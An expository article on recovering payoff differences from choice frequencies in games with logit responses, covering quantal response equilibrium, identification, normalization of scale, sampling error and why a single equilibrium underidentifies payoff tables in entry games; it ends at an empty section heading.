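# Recovering payoff differences from choice frequencies in games with logit responses

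## Games, noisy choice and what it means to identify a payoff

A logit response model describes people or firms who choose better actions more often than worse ones but do not always choose the best. The logarithm of the odds of one action over another is proportional to the difference between their expected payoffs. Economists who know the payoffs can use the model to predict how often each action will occur. They can also try to infer the payoffs when they know only the frequencies. For example, they might use how often a retailer opens in towns where a competitor may also open to estimate what the retailer earns with and without that competitor. Inferring payoffs is harder than predicting frequencies because different payoffs can produce the same frequencies.

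### Payoff tables and expected payoffs

A finite game has a fixed number of players, each with a finite list of actions. In the simplest case, every player picks one action without seeing the others' choices, and the combination of actions determines what each player receives. The payoff table lists those amounts, with one cell for each combination.

The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known example. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) discusses a version that Cooper and colleagues ran in the laboratory and published in 1996. Each player had the following payoffs.

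| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 8 | 0 |
| Defect | 10 | 3.5 |

A player who picks actions at random with fixed probabilities is using a mixed strategy. Against such an opponent, the expected payoff of an action is the average of its payoffs, weighted by the opponent's probabilities. If the opponent cooperates 22% of the time, cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.22 × 8 + 0.78 × 0 = 1.76, and defecting has an expected payoff of 0.22 × 10 + 0.78 × 3.5 = 4.93, which is 3.17 higher.

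Defecting also pays more whatever the opponent does, so the only Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies in which nobody could gain by switching alone) is for both players to defect every time. Cooper's subjects met randomly chosen partners, and in the later rounds they still cooperated 20 to 25% of the time. A theory of noisy choice allows for this cooperation, which a theory of perfect maximizers rules out.

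### The logit response

Write U(a) for the expected payoff of action a. Under the logit response, a player chooses a with probability

p(a) = exp(λU(a)) / Σ exp(λU(b)),

where the sum runs over every available action b, including a itself. The number λ, the precision, sets how strongly choices respond to payoffs. At λ = 0 the player chooses uniformly at random, and as λ grows the probability of the best action approaches 1. Econometricians know the rule as conditional logit and computer scientists as softmax; the latter often work with the temperature, 1/λ.

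Dividing the probabilities of two actions cancels the sum and leaves

ln[p(a)/p(b)] = λ[U(a) − U(b)].

Only payoff differences appear on the right-hand side, so adding the same amount to all of a player's payoffs leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The odds between two actions also do not depend on which other actions are available. That can be a poor assumption when a new action closely resembles an existing one, since the new action should take most of its share from the one it resembles.

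The rule comes from psychology. Louis Thurstone in the 1920s and Duncan Luce in the 1950s studied choices such as which of two lights is brighter, where people are nearly always right when the difference is large but close to guessing when it is small. In Luce's simplest model, the probability of a choice is its intensity divided by the sum of all the intensities. Goeree and colleagues point out that if payoffs replace intensities, the formula fails when payoffs are negative, and adding a constant to every payoff changes the probabilities. Using the exponentials of the payoffs instead solves both problems.

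Economists arrived at the same formula from different assumptions, in work that began with *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (McFadden, 1972). *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2000) contrasts the two traditions. Psychologists regarded choice itself as random, while McFadden treated each person as a maximizer with definite tastes and attributed the randomness to what the analyst does not know about that person.

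Suppose a player picks the action a that maximizes U(a) + ε(a)/λ, where the ε terms are independent draws from the Gumbel (type-I extreme-value) distribution. The probability that a draw is below x is exp(−e^(−x)).

1. Hold ε(a) at some value x. Action a beats action b if ε(b) is below x + λ[U(a) − U(b)], which happens with probability exp(−e^(−x) · e^(−λ[U(a) − U(b)])).
2. Multiply these probabilities over all the other actions, and then by the density of ε(a) at x, which is e^(−x) · exp(−e^(−x)). The product is e^(−x) · exp(−S e^(−x)), where S = Σ exp(−λ[U(a) − U(b)]) and the sum includes b = a.
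3. Integrate over x. The result is 1/S, and multiplying top and bottom by exp(λU(a)) gives the logit formula.

The noise term ε/λ has a standard deviation of about 1.28/λ, so high precision means little noise. This noise distribution is appealing because it gives the integral a simple closed form, though nothing in economics requires it.

### Equilibrium among noisy players

In a game, U(a) depends on what the other players do, and they are noisy too. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, closed the loop by requiring each player to respond to the others' actual probabilities. In a quantal response equilibrium, or QRE, every player's choice probabilities are a noisy response to everyone else's. When the response is logit, the equilibrium is a logit QRE, and for each player i and action a it satisfies

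pᵢ(a) = exp(λUᵢ(a, p₋ᵢ)) / Σ exp(λUᵢ(b, p₋ᵢ)),

where p₋ᵢ stands for the choice probabilities of all the players other than i. The probabilities appear on both sides, which makes the equilibrium a fixed point: put the right probabilities in and the same ones come out.

For example, suppose λ = 0.4 in the prisoner's dilemma and each player first expects the other to cooperate half the time. The logit response to that belief is to cooperate 25% of the time. The response to 25% is about 22.3%, and the response to 22.3% is about 22.0%, where the process settles. This is the logit QRE, and it falls inside the range that Cooper's subjects produced.

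McKelvey and Palfrey proved that an equilibrium of this kind always exists, though some games have several. They also showed that logit QRE approach Nash equilibria as the noise vanishes. With moderate noise, the two can be far apart because each player adjusts to the other's mistakes. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) cites the traveler's dilemma, a game in which two players each name an amount and the one who names less earns a bonus. In some versions, the Nash equilibrium is at the lowest amounts, while the logit equilibrium puts nearly all the probability on the highest.

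### Error or private information

The payoff noise has two main interpretations. In one, players misjudge what an action is worth, perhaps because working it out takes effort, and mistakes that lose them a lot of payoff are rarer than mistakes that lose them little. U is then the payoff the player actually receives on average, and λ measures how well the player chooses.

Under the other interpretation, players make no mistakes. Each firm knows something about its own costs or prospects that its rivals and the economist do not, and it takes the best action given that knowledge. In 1973, John Harsanyi used private payoff disturbances like these to explain why players might appear to randomize. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) explain that this interpretation requires the disturbances to be independent across players, each player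 to see only their own, and everyone to know the payoff table and the distribution of the disturbances. Under these assumptions, a QRE is an ordinary equilibrium of a game with incomplete information.

Both readings lead to the same formula, so choice frequencies alone can't distinguish them, but a recovered payoff means something different under each. If the noise is private information, it is part of what the firm earns, and U is an average over good and bad draws. A firm that enters a market has usually had a good draw, so its typical earnings from entering exceed U. If the noise is error, it adds nothing to the firm's earnings, and the typical earnings from entering are U.

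The private-information reading also limits what the noise can contain. Suppose both firms know that a town is about to get a new motorway junction, but the economist's data omit it. Both firms will be keener to enter, and each will expect the other to be keener too, which independent private noise cannot represent.

QRE assumes that players are right about how often the others choose each action. Goeree and García-Pola (2023), in *S Equilibrium*, rejected this assumption in every game they tested.

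### What "identified" means

The economist Tjalling Koopmans gave the word "identification" its technical sense. In *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (1949), he began with a market in which unobserved shocks shift both the demand line and the supply line. Each observed price and quantity is a point where the two lines cross. Almost any pair of slopes fits the data as well as the true pair, because lines with those slopes can be drawn through every point. Collecting more points does not help. Demand can be recovered if we assume that rainfall affects supply but has no direct effect on demand, because changes in rainfall then shift the supply line without shifting the demand line.

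Koopmans separated two steps that are easily confused. An analyst first uses a sample to estimate the probabilities that generated it, then uses those probabilities to recover the quantities of interest. Identification concerns only the second step. A payoff is identified if only one value of it is consistent with the true choice probabilities and the stated assumptions. If they narrow it to a set of values, it is partially identified.

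Sampling error, unlike a failure of identification, shrinks as data accumulate. If a firm's true probability of entry is 0.75, an economist who estimates it from 100 markets will typically be off by about four percentage points, and one who uses 10,000 markets will typically be off by less than half a point. A failure of identification would remain even if the economist knew the probability exactly. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, says that solving this problem requires stronger assumptions or a different kind of data. This is why Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, places identification logically before estimation and testing.

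Identifying a payoff is also different from testing the model. Koopmans defined identification for a model already "accepted as valid", and a payoff can be identified even in a model that no observation could contradict. If one person chooses between two actions by the logit rule with λ fixed at 1, every choice frequency strictly between 0 and 1 corresponds to exactly one payoff difference. The difference is therefore identified, but no such frequency could contradict the logit rule, because some payoff difference always fits it.

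Haile and colleagues proved that, even when payoffs are known, some QRE will match any choice frequencies in a single game if every action occurs with positive probability and the analyst may tailor the noise distribution. This holds even within fairly narrow classes of distributions. A good fit is then no evidence for the theory. Goeree and colleagues reply that in practice analysts assume independent and identically distributed noise, which does rule out some frequencies. In the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, cooperation could never reach 50% at any positive precision. That restriction is loose, and Goeree and colleagues concede that the theory has little empirical content in a single prisoner's dilemma.

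### Known payoffs in the laboratory, hidden payoffs in the field

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the payoff table, and λ is the unknown. If subjects in Cooper's game cooperate 22% of the time, the log-odds of cooperating are ln(0.22/0.78) ≈ −1.27. The expected payoff difference, worked out above, is −3.17, so λ ≈ −1.27/−3.17 ≈ 0.4. This calculation assumes that subjects care only about their own listed payoffs, and Goeree and colleagues see no general reason to expect the same λ in another experiment with different subjects and different pay.

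Outside the laboratory, the economist wants to estimate the payoffs, but λ is also unknown. The two cannot be separated using choice data alone, because doubling every payoff and halving λ leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. Economists usually set λ = 1, which means measuring payoffs in units of the noise scale. A payoff of 2 is then twice the noise scale, and converting it to dollars requires further information.

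Consider two firms, A and its rival B, that decide at the same time whether to enter a market. Firm A's payoffs are:

| | B enters | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| A enters | m + δ | m |
| A stays out | 0 | 0 |

The base payoff m is what A gets from having the market to itself. The strategic effect δ is the change in A's payoff when B also enters. This effect is likely to be negative if the firms compete for the same customers, but it could be positive if, say, two restaurants on a street draw more diners than one. B has its own payoff table, with a separate base payoff and strategic effect.

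Over many markets with identical conditions, A enters 75% of the time and B 60%. We treat these frequencies as exact probabilities, ignoring sampling error, and assume they come from a single logit QRE. We also set λ = 1 until stated otherwise. With independent noise, both firms should then enter in 45% of markets, A alone in 30%, B alone in 15% and neither in 10%. If both firms entered in much more than 45% of markets, some part of the model would be wrong, whatever the values of m and δ.

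Since B enters with probability 0.6, A's expected payoff is 0.4m + 0.6(m + δ) = m + 0.6δ from entering and zero from staying out. To recover A's payoffs, the economist must first infer the expected payoff difference, m + 0.6δ, from the 75%, and then infer the separate table entries, m and m + δ, from that single value.

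## What one set of choice frequencies reveals

Under the logit response, firm A's 75% corresponds to exactly one expected payoff difference between entering and staying out. The log-odds of two actions a and b are proportional to the difference between their expected payoffs:

ln p(a) − ln p(b) = λ[U(a) − U(b)].

If λ is known, dividing the log ratio of two actions' choice probabilities by λ gives the difference in their expected payoffs. For a player with K actions, the frequencies therefore determine all K − 1 payoff differences from a baseline action. Choice data cannot recover the level of payoffs, because adding the same constant to every payoff leaves the probabilities unchanged. As long as every action has positive probability, some set of payoffs fits, because U(a) = ln p(a)/λ reproduces the frequencies exactly.

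With λ = 1, A's expected payoff difference is ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10, and B's is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. With more than two actions, the economist chooses one as a baseline and repeats the calculation for each of the others. Suppose a retailer with no rivals stays out of 20% of towns, opens a small shop in 50% and opens a large shop in 30%. The small shop's payoff exceeds the payoff from staying out by ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.92, and the large shop's exceeds it by ln(0.3/0.2) ≈ 0.41.

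### Why the inversion works in a game

Predicting behavior in a game means solving for both firms' probabilities together, since each depends on the other. Working backwards from the frequencies is easier because the economist never has to compute an equilibrium. Bajari, Hong and colleagues (2005), in *Estimating Static Models of Strategic Interactions*, use the rivals' observed frequencies to turn the game into a set of ordinary choice problems, one for each player. Firm A can't see B's private noise, so A knows only that B enters with probability 0.6. The game affects A's choice only through A's expected payoffs given that probability, so A faces an ordinary choice between two options. The method works even if the game has other equilibria, provided that all the observations come from the same one.

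A's own frequency gives the expected payoff difference of 1.10, and B's frequency gives the weight on δ, so 1.10 = m + 0.6δ. If A wrongly believed that B entered only 30% of the time, A's 75% would still imply an expected payoff difference of 1.10, but that difference would equal m + 0.3δ. Xie (2022), in *Nonparametric Identification of Incomplete Information Discrete Games with Non-equilibrium Behaviors*, relies on this separation to study games in which players' beliefs may be wrong.

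The 1.10 equals A's expected payoff from entering only because A's payoff from staying out is assumed to be zero. Bajari and colleagues make the same assumption for every combination of the rivals' actions. This is a stronger assumption in a game than in a problem with one decision maker. Suppose A already owns a shop in the next town, and B's entry would take the same amount of business from that shop whether or not A enters here. The loss lowers A's payoff from both actions equally, so it has no effect on A's choice frequencies. The recovered δ is therefore the effect of B's entry on A's gain from entering, which can differ a good deal from the harm B does to A. Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, cites work by Bhattacharya, Dupas and Kanaya on the consequences for policy. Setting the payoff of the outside option to zero is harmless for welfare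 analysis in standard discrete choice, but not when people's payoffs depend on what others do, because a policy can then change the payoff of the outside option too.

### Other noise distributions

The inversion doesn't depend on the logit formula. In *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, Hotz and Miller (1993) proved that, given the distribution of the noise, the map from value differences to choice probabilities has an inverse. They were studying decisions over a lifetime, using data from the 1975 National Fertility Survey on married couples who chose between no contraception, temporary contraception and sterilization. Each choice affects which children a couple may have later, so its payoff includes the value of everything that follows. Earlier researchers had usually computed that value by solving the whole lifetime problem backwards from the end for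 each trial set of parameters. With the inverse, Hotz and Miller could estimate how often couples in each situation made each choice and use those frequencies to replace much of the computation.

An inverse of this kind guarantees that no two sets of payoff differences give the same probabilities, but not that every set of probabilities comes from some payoffs. Norets and Takahashi (2013), in *On the surjectivity of the mapping between utilities and choice probabilities*, point out that Hotz and Miller had not shown the second property. Without it, an economist who assumed, say, normally distributed noise might estimate a set of frequencies that no payoffs could produce, and the second step of the method would fail.

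Norets and Takahashi showed that if the noise has a probability density, every set of strictly positive choice probabilities has payoffs that generate it. If the support of the noise (roughly, the set of values it can take) is also connected, meaning all in one piece, those payoffs are unique up to a constant. If the noise can take any value, payoff differences and strictly positive choice probabilities match one to one.

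Their proof that suitable payoffs exist uses a theorem from topology, but the argument for uniqueness is short:

1. Suppose two sets of payoffs, old and new, give the same positive probabilities. Find the actions whose payoffs rise the most (or fall the least) between the old set and the new, and call them the favored actions.
2. If every action is favored, the two sets differ only by a constant and the payoff differences are the same.
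3. If not, the favored actions have gained on all the others. Any noise draw that used to make a favored action the best choice still does.
4. Because the support is connected, there is also a positive probability of draws that used to make some other action best and now make a favored one best. The favored actions must then be more frequent under the new payoffs, which contradicts the first step.

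The support of the noise has to be in one piece because a gap can make different payoff differences produce the same choice frequency. Suppose a firm chooses between entering and staying out, and the net noise (the noise on entering minus the noise on staying out) is equally likely to fall between −2 and −1 or between 1 and 2. The firm then enters half the time at every payoff difference from −1 to 1, so a frequency of 50% can't distinguish 0.9 from −0.9. Bounded noise causes a milder problem. Once the payoff difference exceeds the largest possible noise, the firm always enters, so all larger differences produce the same frequency.

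The recovered payoff difference depends on the noise distribution. A's 75% implies a difference of 1.10 under logit noise and 0.67 if the net noise is standard normal. Most of that gap comes from units, since the logit's net noise has a standard deviation of about 1.81 rather than 1. Measured in standard deviations, the differences are 0.61 and 0.67. Norets and Takahashi note that the frequencies alone cannot show which distribution is right.

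### What the logit form adds

Logit has explicit formulas for getting probabilities from payoffs and payoffs from probabilities. Bajari and colleagues explain that with normal noise and several actions, the economist has to solve a system of nonlinear equations to get the payoffs.

Logit also satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds between two actions do not depend on the others. Luce originally derived the logit formula from this property, as Train (2010) recounts in *Logit*. Each payoff difference can therefore be recovered from just two frequencies. The retailer's small shop is worth ln(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.51 more than its large one, and an economist could calculate this from a list of the shops the retailer opened, without knowing how many towns it passed over. With independent normal noise, recovering the same difference would require all three frequencies.

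The economist must still list the retailer's actions correctly. Suppose the records show only whether the retailer opened a shop, not its size. The log-odds of opening are ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39, which is higher than the payoff difference for either kind of shop (0.92 and 0.41). Opening has two chances of a good noise draw and staying out has one, so treating the two kinds of shop as one action makes opening look more profitable than it is.

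### Precision and the scale of payoffs

So far we have assumed that the precision λ is known. If it is unknown, the log-odds give only the product λ[U(a) − U(b)]. Firm A's log-odds of 1.10 fit a precision of 1 and a payoff difference of 1.10 as well as they fit a precision of 0.1 and a difference of 11. A careful firm with little at stake can therefore enter as often as a careless firm with a lot at stake. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025), which estimates payoffs and temperature jointly, describes the same ambiguity.

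To resolve it, the economist needs either more information or a convention, called a normalization. The table applies the main ones to the retailer.

| Normalization | Small shop, relative to staying out | Large shop, relative to staying out | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 0.92 | 0.41 | Payoffs in units of the noise scale |
| One payoff known: the small shop is worth $200,000 | $200,000 | $88,500 | Dollar values for the same player's other payoffs |
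| Known norm: the squares of the two payoffs sum to 25 | 4.57 | 2.02 | A value for λ, here 0.20, and payoffs in the units of the norm |
| Money payoffs: a $10,000 opening fee lowers the log-odds of each shop by 0.05 | $183,000 | $81,000 | Dollar values without knowing any payoff in advance |

The first is a convention and can't be wrong, though it's easy to misread. Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, warns that a scale parameter still exists even if the data cannot identify it, which matters when someone applies the estimated model in a new setting where the noise may be larger or smaller. The other three rest on factual assumptions that could be wrong. If the true value of the small shop were $100,000, every dollar figure in the second row would be twice as high as it should be. A wrong norm would cause similar errors. In all four rows, though, the small shop is worth about 2.3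 times as much as the large one.

In laboratory experiments, λ is the unknown, and its unit depends on the monetary unit of the payoffs. McKelvey and Palfrey converted the payoffs in their 1995 paper to 1982 US cents, according to *Doing statistical game theory*, a tutorial for the game-theory software Gambit. A λ estimated from those payoffs measures how strongly choices respond to a payoff difference of one 1982 cent.

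Gao gives a general test of which conclusions depend on the normalization. The test groups together all combinations of payoffs and noise that are equivalent under the model, such as one combination and another with both the payoffs and the noise scale doubled. The data can identify a quantity only if it has the same value throughout each group. Choice probabilities and market shares meet this condition, but levels of welfare do not, and percentage changes in welfare generally don't either.

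Percentages are particularly easy to get wrong. Suppose that A's frequency of entry rises from 75% to 90% after a change in the tax code, while its λ stays the same. Its log-odds go from 1.10 to 2.20, so its expected gain from entering, relative to staying out, has doubled. The percentage rise in its expected payoff from entering depends on what staying out is worth. If staying out is worth 0, that payoff has risen by 100%, but if staying out is worth 1, it has gone from 2.10 to 3.20, a rise of 52%. Gao compares this with a day that warms from 1°C to 11°C, an increase of 1,000% in Celsius and 3.6% in kelvins.

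### Comparing one player with another

A's log-odds are 2.7 times B's, but their expected payoff differences may not have the same ratio, because the firms may differ in precision. If A's λ is 1 and B's is 0.2, B's expected payoff difference is 0.41/0.2 ≈ 2.0, well above A's 1.10. Setting λ = 1 for both firms measures each firm's payoffs relative to its own noise, and the choice data do not determine how the two noise scales compare.

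Other conclusions hold even if λ differs between players. Since λ is positive, log-odds above zero mean that the action has the higher expected payoff, so both A and B gain on average from entering. The frequencies also identify the ranking of each player's actions and the ratios between that player's payoff differences, because the same λ multiplies all of those differences.

Experiments give good reason to expect precision, λ, to differ between players. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer) reports significant evidence, from games designed to compare models of such differences, that some people respond to payoffs more strongly than others. *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* (McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey, 1999) tests the effect of varying the size of the payoffs. If λ is fixed, raising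 all the payoffs in proportion should change behavior exactly as raising λ by the same proportion would. The data gave this prediction little support, and a model that let precision differ between players fit significantly better. The weak support for the prediction also casts doubt on using a λ estimated at one level of stakes to convert log-odds into money at another.

Differences in precision also distort estimates when players are pooled. *Homogeneity Bias* notes that most experimental studies estimate a single λ for a whole group of subjects. Suppose one action is worth 2 more than the alternative to every subject, and half the subjects have λ = 0.2 while the other half have λ = 2. The first half choose the better action about 60% of the time and the second half 98%, for an overall frequency of 79%. The log-odds of 79% are about 1.33, which implies λ ≈ 0.66, although the average λ in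 the group is 1.1. An economist who knew the average λ and used it to infer the payoff difference would get 1.2 instead of 2.

### Sampling error

Real data give an estimate of A's probability of entry, and errors in that estimate carry over to the log-odds. If A enters a share p̂ of N independent markets, the standard error of p̂ is √(p(1−p)/N). A small change in p changes ln[p/(1−p)] by 1/(p(1−p)) times as much. Multiplying the two gives the approximate standard error of the log-odds:

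1/√(Np(1−p)).

For N = 400 and p = 0.75, the standard error is 1/√75 ≈ 0.12 when λ = 1, and a 95% confidence interval for A's expected payoff difference runs from about 0.87 to 1.32. For any other known λ, the economist divides the estimate and its standard error by λ. Halving the standard error requires four times as many markets.

This holds only if the markets are independent. If A's managers decide for ten neighboring towns at a time and always treat them alike, 400 towns give only 40 separate decisions and the standard error is 0.37.

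With more than two actions, the standard error for a pair of actions a and b is √(1/n(a) + 1/n(b)), where n(a) and n(b) are the numbers of times the player chose each. The rarer action contributes most of this sum. If the player chose a large shop 1,000 times and a small shop three times, the standard error is about 0.58, and observing more large-shop choices would barely reduce it.

The table shows how the error grows as entry becomes nearly certain, still with 400 markets.

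| True probability of entry | Log-odds | Approximate standard error | Chance that A enters every market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.10 | nearly 0 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.12 | nearly 0 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.23 | nearly 0 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.50 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 1.58 | 67% |

At 99%, the estimate depends on a few markets. If A stays out of four of the 400, the estimated log-odds are 4.60, and if it stays out of two, they are 5.29. In the last row, the standard error is not a useful guide because the most likely outcome is that A never stays out.

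When that happens, the formula gives ln(1/0), which is infinite and would mean that A gains infinitely much from entering. A more sensible interpretation is that A stays out so rarely that 400 markets were too few to observe it. The data still give a lower bound on the payoff difference, but no upper bound. If A's true probability of entry were below 99.25%, the chance of 400 entries in a row would be less than 5%, so with 95% confidence the log-odds are at least 4.9. A may also never have had the option of staying out, perhaps because it had already signed leases, in which case its entries give no information about its payoffs.

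A common fix for zero counts is to add a small number to every count before taking logarithms. Adding 1 gives log-odds of 5.99, adding 0.5 gives 6.69 and adding 0.01 gives 10.60, so the result depends mostly on the number added. Gao criticizes replacing log(Y) with log(1 + Y) to handle zeros for the same reason, and proves that no such fix can keep all the desirable properties of the original quantity.

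Hotz and Miller faced this problem because their method needs choice frequencies for every history a couple might have, and some histories may be rare or missing from the sample. They warn that such histories can make the simplest version of their estimator unusable. They dealt with this by averaging over couples with similar histories, which introduces bias to the extent that those couples choose differently.

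## Why one equilibrium does not pin down the payoff table

The choice frequencies give the economist one equation for firm A's payoffs, m + 0.6δ = 1.10. A's payoff table has two unknown entries, so infinitely many pairs of base payoff m and strategic effect δ fit the frequencies exactly. Here are four of them, with the entry rates they imply for A.

| Base payoff m | Strategic effect δ | B enters 60% of the time | B never enters | B always enters |
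|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 2 | 75% | 47% | 87% |
| 1.10 | 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2.30 | −2 | 75% | 91% | 57% |
| 4.10 | −5 | 75% | 98% | 29% |

In the top row, B brings A customers, so A's entry rate would fall to 47% if B went bankrupt. In the bottom row, B's entry makes a profitable market unprofitable for A, so A's entry rate would instead rise to 98%. We cannot even tell from the frequencies whether A gains or loses from B's presence.

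Many pairs fit because A's payoffs can change without changing its expected payoff from entering. For example, we can add 0.6 to A's payoff from entering alone and subtract 0.4 from its payoff from entering alongside B. Since B stays out 40% of the time, the expected gain is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the expected loss is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The logit response depends only on expected payoffs, so this change, or any multiple of it, leaves A's entry rate at 75%. Making the change twice turns the pair (1.10, 0) into (2.30, −2), where the second number is the effect of B's entry on A's payoff from entering.

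The pairs of m and δ that fit form an infinite straight line, which further assumptions can cut down to a segment. If the economist assumes that competition never helps A (δ ≤ 0), then m is at least 1.10, and A would enter at least 75% of the time if B were gone. If the economist also assumes that A at least breaks even on average when it shares the market (m + δ ≥ 0), then m is at most 2.75, and A's entry rate without B is between 75% and 94%. Both m and this prediction are then partially identified. Economists often want the prediction rather than the payoffs, so some papers study predictions directly, without first recovering the payoffs. *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games* (2024) does this for a wide range of changes to a game, including taxes and subsidies on particular actions.

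### Counting equations and unknowns

The same shortage of equations arises in almost every game. Suppose player i has J actions, one of which is the baseline, and let N be the number of combinations of actions the opponents could take. For each action a other than the baseline, the table contains N payoff differences d(a, a₋ᵢ), one for each combination a₋ᵢ. The log-odds of a against the baseline give a single equation for all of them:

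Σ p(a₋ᵢ) d(a, a₋ᵢ) = (1/λ) ln[pᵢ(a)/pᵢ(baseline)],

where the sum runs over the opponents' combinations and p(a₋ᵢ) is the probability of each. Player i therefore has (J − 1)N unknown payoff differences and J − 1 equations, which leaves a shortfall of (J − 1)(N − 1). In a game between two players with J and L actions, the shortfall is (J − 1)(L − 1) for each of them. It disappears only if player i has no choice to make or the opponents have only one thing they can do.

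| Game | Unknown payoff differences per player | Equations per player | Shortfall per player | Shortfall in the whole game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, two actions each | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Two players, three actions each | 6 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Three players, two actions each | 4 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Ten players, two actions each | 512 | 1 | 511 | 5,110 |

Bajari and colleagues count n × K × (K + 1)^(n−1) unknowns in a game with n players who each have K actions besides the baseline. Their 2005 draft compares these with n × (K + 1) expected payoffs, one for each action of each player. However, they have already set the baseline's expected payoff to zero, so only n × K of those values come from the data. With three players and two actions each, including the baseline (K = 1), there are 12 unknowns and three equations.

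The equations also have no unknowns in common. B's log-odds depend on B's payoffs, and a retailer's log-odds of opening a small shop depend only on what small shops earn relative to staying out. Unless the economist assumes some connection between these payoffs, an equation for one does not help recover the others.

Simplifying the payoffs leaves fewer unknowns, but still too many. If each of ten firms cared only about how many rivals entered, each firm's unknowns would fall from 512 to ten. If every additional rival also reduced a firm's payoff by the same amount, only two unknowns would remain, a base payoff and a strategic effect, as in the game between A and B. One equilibrium gives only one equation per firm, which is not enough to determine both.

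### Why more observations do not help

With 400 markets, the standard error of A's log-odds is about 0.12, so the data confine m and δ to a narrow band around the line. Observing more markets makes the band narrower but not shorter, because B also enters 60% of the time in the new markets, so the weights on A's two payoffs are the same as before.

In this game, A enters 75% of the markets B entered and 75% of the markets B stayed out of, because A's choice can respond to B's probability of entry but not to B's actual decision. The economist therefore cannot find δ by comparing the two groups.

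Suppose A had instead entered 65% of the markets with B and 90% of those without B. The difference would be evidence against the model, even though it might look like evidence that competition deters A. A might, for example, have seen B's decision before making its own. To get a second equation for m and δ, the economist needs markets in which B enters at a different rate while A's payoffs stay the same.

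### Predicting the effects of a subsidy

Some predictions depend only on the expected payoff difference. Suppose the government pays A a subsidy worth 1 (in units of the noise scale) for entering. If B kept entering 60% of the time, A's log-odds of entering would rise from 1.10 to 2.10 and its entry rate would rise to 89%, whichever pair on the line is true.

But B will notice that A now enters more often, and B's payoffs are also unknown. They satisfy m_B + 0.75δ_B = 0.41, which again leaves a whole line of possibilities. Suppose the strategic effect is the same for both firms, and solve for the new logit QRE:

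| Strategic effect for both firms | A's entry rate with the subsidy | B's entry rate with the subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 67% |
| 0 | 89% | 60% |
| −2 | 90% | 52% |

The prediction for A hardly varies, but the subsidy could make B enter more, less or just as often. A government worried about driving B out of the market would learn nothing useful from the original frequencies.

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2017), in *On the non-identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete games*, give an example in which two firms decide each period whether to be active, knowing which of them was active in the previous period. A firm earns 1.2 if it is active alone and loses 1.2 if both are active. Starting up costs 0.2, and closing down brings in 0.1. The noise is normal rather than Gumbel. In a symmetric equilibrium, each firm enters an empty market 57.6% of the time.

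A firm's payoff can depend on both firms' current and previous actions, which gives 16 combinations, but a symmetric equilibrium yields only four choice probabilities. Many other payoff tables therefore fit the same probabilities. In one of them, a firm earns nothing unless both firms are active, and the remaining entries are set so that the choice probabilities match those of the true table.

If the cost of entry rises by 0.25 and the rival keeps its old strategy, the rate of entry into an empty market falls from 57.6% to 52.7% under either table. When both firms adjust, the rate rises to 63.4% under the true table and falls to 51.6% under the alternative. Under the true table, the higher cost protects a firm already in the market, because the chance that an outsider enters against it falls from 30.5% to 20.7%. This makes entering first more attractive. Under the alternative table, a firm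 alone in the market earns nothing, so firms lack this incentive.

The predictions conflict because the new equilibrium under one payoff table is not an equilibrium under the other. Multiple equilibria are not the cause, since Kalouptsidi and colleagues always select a symmetric equilibrium. They conjecture that the same problem affects all practically relevant predictions in dynamic games. The review *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) gives the same explanation, that a change in one firm's payoffs changes its behavior and therefore its rival's best response.

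### Comparison with exact Nash play

Suppose the firms made no errors and had no private information. A would then randomize only if entering and staying out had equal expected payoffs, so its payoffs would have to satisfy m + 0.6δ = 0. This is the limit of the logit equation, m + 0.6δ = 1.10/λ, as the precision λ grows. A's 75% entry rate would no longer provide information about A's payoffs, because an indifferent player could enter at any rate. It would restrict only B's payoffs, since A must enter at a rate that keeps B indifferent.

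The indifference condition fixes the ratio of m to δ but not their size, because there is no noise to set their scale. It doesn't fix their signs either. The (m, δ) pairs (0.6, −1), (6, −10) and (−0.6, 1) all satisfy it.

A pure equilibrium, in which nobody randomizes, reveals less. If both firms always enter, the economist learns only that m + δ ≥ 0 for A. In general, a player who mixes among k of J actions gives k − 1 equations, and each unused action gives only an inequality. The logit response always gives J − 1 equations because every action has positive probability. This extra information comes from the assumed noise distribution, which converts a frequency such as 75% into a distance from indifference.

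Field studies that assume Nash play often let payoffs vary between markets in ways that both firms can see but the economist cannot. If each firm would profit alone but lose money against the other, these models have two pure equilibria, one in which only A enters and one in which only B does, and the theory doesn't determine which will occur. *Estimating Discrete Games of Complete Information* (2022) notes that economists can identify payoffs by assuming how firms select an equilibrium or which firm moves first, but that an ad hoc assumption may be wrong. Kline, Pakes and Tamer (2021), in *Moment Inequalities and Partial Identification in Industrial Organization*, review methods for models in which payoffs are only partially identified.

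### Payoff changes that never affect behavior

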